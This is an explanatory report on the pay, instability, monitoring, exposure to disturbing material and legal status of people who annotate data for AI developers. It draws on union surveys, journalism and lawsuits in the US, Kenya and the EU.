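On piecework platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, annotators choose small tasks and receive a fixed price for each. In a 2016 Pew survey cited by ICCR, a coalition of investors, 52% of Mechanical Turk workers said they made less than $5 an hour. Hara and colleagues (2018) instead recorded the activity of 2,676 workers on the platform. Their median earnings were about $2 an hour, counting time spent searching for tasks and doing work that earned nothing, and only 4% made more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Both studies are old, and many of the tasks were unrelated to language models.

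Raters in the United States earn more. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey published by AWU-CWA and TechEquity in September 2025, found a median wage of $15 an hour.

Professionals can earn far more than that. In January 2026, Mercor advertised hourly rates from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and gave its average as $86 (Fortune, 2026). By October, rates above $150 were on offer, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

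Mercor's contractors earn an average of $86 an hour, but the typical contractor may not have a well-paid full-time job. The company's 30,000 contractors share about $4 million a day, or about $133 each, which is about an hour and a half's pay at the average rate. Either most contractors work very little, or the average gives too much weight to short, high-paying projects.

| Workers | Date | Hourly pay | Basis |
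|---|---|---|---|
| Sama staff labelling text for OpenAI | 2021–22 | $1.32–2 after tax | Documents and interviews |
| Mechanical Turk workers | Published 2018 | About $2 (median) | Recorded activity |
| US data workers | 2025 | $15 (median) | Union survey |
| Professionals at Mercor | January 2026 | $10–150 | Job listings |

### A union's survey of US data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company, ran the 2025 survey with TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July, 160 workers from 28 vendors responded, and 15 of them gave interviews. Their jobs included rating search results, evaluating chatbots and writing content.

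The hourly wage leaves out much of what they reported:

| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Wait more than eight hours a week | 26% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Receive no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
| Receive no pay for training | 26% |
| Have health insurance from their employer | 23% |
| Rely on public assistance | 25% |

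The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $435. With eight more hours of unpaid waiting, that person's effective wage would be $11.76 an hour.

Unpaid training was more common among independent contractors, at 56%. Contractors and full-time employees both earned a median of about $21 an hour, while part-time employees earned $14.60. Contractors have to pay the employer's share of payroll taxes themselves, so the same hourly rate is worth less to them.

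TechEquity and the union, AWU-CWA, tested the questions on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks. Their form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said that the results would support "worker organizations working to build worker power". People with complaints therefore had more reason to answer. Some of the results also come from very few people. Only 22 respondents had calculated their pay including waiting time, and 73% of them believed it had sometimes fallen below the minimum wage. The published figures sometimes conflict, with contractors making up 23% of the sample in one place and 19% in another.

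The union's survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting and testing occur at many vendors, but it doesn't measure what share of all US annotators experience them. An academic survey described by UCLA Anderson Review has a similar limit, because the researchers looked for people active on several platforms, not a representative sample. About 60% of its participants did the work alongside another job, compared with 55% in the union's survey, so the union's respondents don't look unusual in this respect at least.

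The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) said in its press release that the poor conditions seen in the Global South are also widespread in the United States. That may be true of insecurity and exposure to disturbing material, but it is harder to defend for pay. The median US respondent earned more than seven times as much per hour as the best-paid workers in TIME's report, and living costs in the two countries probably differ by less than that.

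### Why projects stop and start

The 凤凰网 feature about Katya, the content marketer who worked for Mercor, is a Chinese version of *You Could Be Next* (2026), an article by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms. Unhappy workers may have been more willing to talk, but people who had managed projects at data companies described the same pattern.

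When a developer finds that its model is weak at, say, chemistry, it orders data from a vendor. The vendor recruits chemists, who work until they have produced enough for a batch. The work then stops while the developer trains on the batch and measures the effect. This is a sensible way to select data, but the chemists earn nothing from the project during the pause and don't know whether the work will resume.

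If the developer wants more data, it often asks for something slightly different. The new tasks may take longer than the vendor assumed when it quoted a price, so the vendor cuts pay or gives workers less time for each task. The developer may also decide it has enough data, switch vendors, or want only organic chemists from then on.

Katya's third project was nearly identical to her first, except that she now had to write requests that made the model fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on.

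The largest pay cut in the article affected people tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor. About 5,000 people worked on the project, at $21 an hour. In November 2025, Mercor ended it early, citing "scope changes", and invited thousands of them to a new project, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour. The new rate was below California's minimum wage of $16.50. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't recruit in states with a minimum wage above the new rate, but would let people already on the project continue.

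Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, wrote on Longreads that she started and stopped work on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Workers on Surge AI's platform, DataAnnotation, often learn they have lost the job only when they log in and see no tasks, which they call "the dash of death".

Vendors can respond to unpredictable orders by keeping more contractors on call than they need. Waiting contractors cost a vendor almost nothing, and a surplus means somebody will start as soon as tasks arrive. A senior employee of one vendor told Dzieza that every vendor avoids making real promises to workers, and that developers also withhold information from vendors.

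Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that projects can extend, pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. In response to details from Fowler's account, Mercor said it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

### Work that earns nothing

Some ways of selecting data shift the risk of failure to the annotator. When developers want only requests that their models can't handle, an annotator can spend hours on a good request and have nothing to submit because the model handled it. One former worker on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, had two hours to make a model misbehave and was paid nothing if they failed. Such tasks become harder as the model improves, so an hour of work yields less data.

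Time limits have a similar effect. In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short. A rater at Telus, another vendor, reported having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Raters of Google's AI at GlobalLogic told the Guardian in 2025 about similar pressure, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). One rater's limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15.

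Vendors also reject work and suspend annotators, often automatically. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of respondents had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Only 14% said the standards they had to meet were completely clear. A Mechanical Turk worker said the platform keeps its reasons vague to deter scammers. Vendors do have to catch cheats, but vague reasons also prevent honest annotators from correcting their mistakes.

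### Monitoring and secrecy

Mercor contractors install a program called Insightful, which tracks what they do on their computers. It can label time as "unproductive", and Mercor may then deduct that time from their pay. It also prompts them to confirm they are working if they haven't typed for a few minutes. Companies say they use such software to count hours accurately and stop people from using AI to do the work.

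One contractor, a television writer called Chris in the article, switched the program off while he read instructions to appear faster. When he exceeded the target time, he turned it off and kept working unpaid. He had seen others mention in the project's Slack channel that they had run over, and they were gone the next day. If many contractors do this, the vendor's records will understate how long tasks take, and a manager who relies on them will set even shorter targets.

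Mercor strongly disputes the claims about this monitoring in the lawsuits that followed its data breach, BHRRC reports.

Secrecy protects developers, because their instructions to annotators could reveal to a competitor what their models can't do. It also weakens the annotators' position. Many don't know which company they are working for, and those who find out aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. A Mercor agreement let contractors describe their work only in broad terms, such as providing expertise "to improve models for a top AI lab".

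This makes it hard for annotators to show their next employer what they have done, or to find out what others earn for the same task. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that developers benefit because annotators can't use their experience to bargain for higher pay.

### Disturbing material

Training a model to recognise or refuse harmful requests requires examples of harmful text, which people have to write or label. In the union's survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. Others could opt out in theory but feared they would have no other tasks. A Telus worker described videos of people dying and of cats being tortured.

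Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer offered no mental health services, and 1% had a limit on how long they could spend on such material. Some workers also encountered it without warning. One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that her job description hadn't mentioned violent and sexually explicit material. A lawsuit filed in December 2025 alleges that a man learned only after accepting a Mercor project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing access to work if he stopped.

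The survey didn't test anyone's health. In a Tech Policy Press feature on the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers research their own industry, one speaker describes nightmares about doing the work. In a Kenyan lawsuit over working conditions, a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators, who did related work, with post-traumatic stress disorder. Because the moderators were suing and there was no comparison group, the rate of diagnosis can't be applied to other workplaces. Moderators also see images and videos all day, while many annotators mostly read text.

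Developers could use LLM judges for some of this labelling, as they have for web pages. People would still need to check a sample of the judges' decisions, but they would read much less of the material.

### Why people take the work

Many annotators want to keep these jobs, but with better pay and conditions. They told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they valued working from home and choosing their hours. Thirty-four percent of respondents had a disability. One contractor on Google projects had moved to online work after catching Covid three times at an on-campus job, with worse long-term symptoms each time. A mother in Pennsylvania who couldn't afford childcare rated content while her daughter napped.

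Some people also earn well. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and Katya said her first project was "like having a real job". In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Mercor's chief executive discusses why the company pays poets $150 an hour. Foody had earlier criticised Scale AI and argued that treating talented people well matters most in this market. Workers who joined Mercor during its early expansion reported better pay than elsewhere and human supervisors who answered questions.

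People who had managed projects at data companies told Dzieza that vendors often start with better conditions, then let them worsen as they compete for large contracts. That would explain why early and later accounts of Mercor differ so much.

How much the instability hurts probably depends on what else a person earns. A practising lawyer who writes rubrics in the evening can manage without the income from a cancelled project, but someone who has lost a full-time job can end up missing the rent. Katya eventually applied to work at a coffee shop, where the wage was lower but she would know her hours from week to week.

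### Training a replacement

In the union's survey, 36% of annotators believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's. Futurism (2026), citing Wall Street Journal interviews, describes Mercor contractors who teach models the work they used to do.

The best evidence is of particular tasks disappearing. A linguist who spent a year writing rubrics initially submitted three or four a week. By late 2025, the models could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he struggled to complete one a week. The project ended, and five months later he had not found other work. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, said that a model she was training no longer needed her corrections after about a week, according to *Human Resources Director*.

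These people ran out of training work, which is different from linguists or speech pathologists losing their ordinary jobs. A model can learn to answer one project's questions and still fail at much of what a speech pathologist does with patients. Some annotators had already lost work to AI before they started training it. Chris's former employer had started using ChatGPT to draft television episodes. His case shows that automation supplies vendors with recruits, but nobody can trace that automation back to data that television writers produced.

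An individual annotator can do little about this. If one screenwriter refuses a project, the vendor hires another, and the model learns much the same thing. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, therefore suggests union-like organisations that would own data collectively, so that companies can't play workers off against one another. Such an organisation would have to include so many of an occupation's workers that developers couldn't buy the data they need from the rest, which seems difficult when vendors recruit worldwide.

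Foody expects professionals to move from repetitive analysis to building the environments in which AI agents train. That could keep some of them employed for years, but few might be needed, because each environment can produce training data repeatedly.

### Whether conditions affect the labels

Annotators often say that bad conditions lead to bad data. A former Outlier worker said that reviewers without the relevant training marked down specialists' answers, and that managers told the specialists to make up for it with more work instead of appealing. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. Unclear questions are known to cause disagreement between annotators.

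Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised AI answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This yields more ratings, but a rater who understands only the introduction to a medical answer may miss an error in the dosage.

Time pressure can damage the data. One retail expert's target at Mercor fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to make her prompts harder for a model to answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Chatbots had therefore helped write prompts that the client was paying for a human expert to write.

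None of these surveys or interviews measured accuracy, so they can't show how common such damage is. An older experiment suggests that higher pay alone doesn't fix it. Mason and Watts (2009) varied what they paid Mechanical Turk workers for putting traffic images in order and solving word puzzles. Higher-paid workers did more work, but no more accurately. The payments were tiny and the tasks simple, and the experiment didn't test time limits or the effect of losing experienced people.

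Vendors could easily test the effect of time limits, since they already mix questions with known answers into ordinary work. They would randomly assign annotators a generous or a strict limit and compare their accuracy on those questions. The same experiment with pay would need to run for months, because a pay cut may do most of its harm by driving away the best annotators. If strict limits lower accuracy, a developer that bargains for a lower price per task may also get less accurate data.

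### Contractors or employees

In the United States, most of the legal disputes are about whether annotators are employees or independent contractors. Employees have a right to a minimum wage and overtime pay. Independent contractors don't, and they also pay for their own health insurance and time off. Vendors classify many annotators as contractors, so it costs vendors little to keep them waiting for work.

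California presumes that a worker is an employee. To overcome this, a company has to prove all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

- A: the worker is free from its control
- B: the work is outside its usual business
- C: the worker has an independent business of the same kind

Part B looks especially hard for a data vendor to prove, because it sells annotation. A vendor could argue that its business is matching experts with clients, but that argument is harder to make if it also sets the tasks, checks the results and monitors the experts' screens.

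Steve McKinney, a former annotator, sued Scale AI in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged in his complaint that the company had promised $25–40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny payment. He also alleged that Scale took screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

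Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, less than 0.05% of its $29 billion valuation. The settlement covers people who worked for it while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, and a San Francisco court has given it preliminary approval, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, reads the settlement as a sign that Scale would have struggled with parts A and B. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Because Scale settled, the court didn't decide whether its annotators were employees, and other vendors can still argue that theirs are not.

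In May 2025, Clarkson Law Firm sued Surge AI on behalf of workers, alleging intentional misclassification and failure to pay the minimum wage. In the six months before Dzieza's article appeared in March 2026, workers filed three class actions accusing Mercor of misclassification, separate from the suits over the data breach. In another suit against Scale, Outlier workers allege psychological harm from having to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate safeguards.

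Workers can be classified differently while doing similar work. According to her complaint against Scale, Chloe Agape started as a contractor in November 2023, became an hourly employee by March 2024 and had a salary by June, but did similar work throughout. She filed the complaint on 9 May 2025, the day the federal Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale, Gazetteer SF reported. Without a federal case, annotators have to rely more on private lawsuits and state law, and few states are as strict as California.

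### Kenya, Europe and the ILO

The main Kenyan cases test whether a client can be liable for conditions at its vendor. Former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama sued both Sama and Meta. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the cases go ahead. That ruling was about jurisdiction and doesn't establish that Meta did anything wrong. The cases concern content moderation, but the same reasoning could apply to a developer that buys annotation through a Kenyan vendor.

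The European Union's Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, that law must presume the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides which facts count, so the same annotator could be an employee in one country and a contractor in another.

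The directive covers work done online as well as driving and delivery, and it applies to people working in the EU even if the platform is American. It also addresses several of US annotators' complaints. A platform may not use automated systems to collect data while people aren't working or to process data about their emotional state. A human has to make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform has to explain it in writing. Annotators in the EU could still lose work, because the directive doesn't oblige a developer to keep ordering data, and a vendor could respond by recruiting outside Europe.

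The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, has long reported that online piecework often pays less than the minimum wage. At its conference in June 2025, governments, employers and unions agreed to make a new standard on platform work a binding convention, accompanied by non-binding guidance, and scheduled final negotiations for June 2026. An ILO convention binds only countries that ratify it, and the United States has ratified very few.

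### Organising

Annotators have few opportunities to organise. They work from home under code names, often for a few weeks at a time, and risk losing access to work if they discuss it. When Mercor moved the Instagram taggers to the $16 project, it also removed the channels for support and casual conversation and stopped people from messaging one another directly. Workers complained on Mercor's Reddit forum, but company representatives, who moderated it, quickly deleted the posts. The workers then set up two forums of their own.

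Moderators and annotators in Nairobi, including people who had worked on ChatGPT, voted to form a union in May 2023. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union represents some of the contractors who rate Google's products, and it uses its survey partly to recruit members.

Glenn Danas, a Clarkson lawyer who is suing Mercor, compares annotators with Uber drivers, who also fought over their status as contractors. Uber's drivers must work in a particular city, so they can organise there and press for local rules, but a vendor can move most annotation to places where people accept lower pay. The vendor has less choice of location when a project needs, say, physicians who know the US health system. Specialists with scarce local knowledge are therefore probably in the best position to bargain, though they are also the most likely to have another job to go back to.
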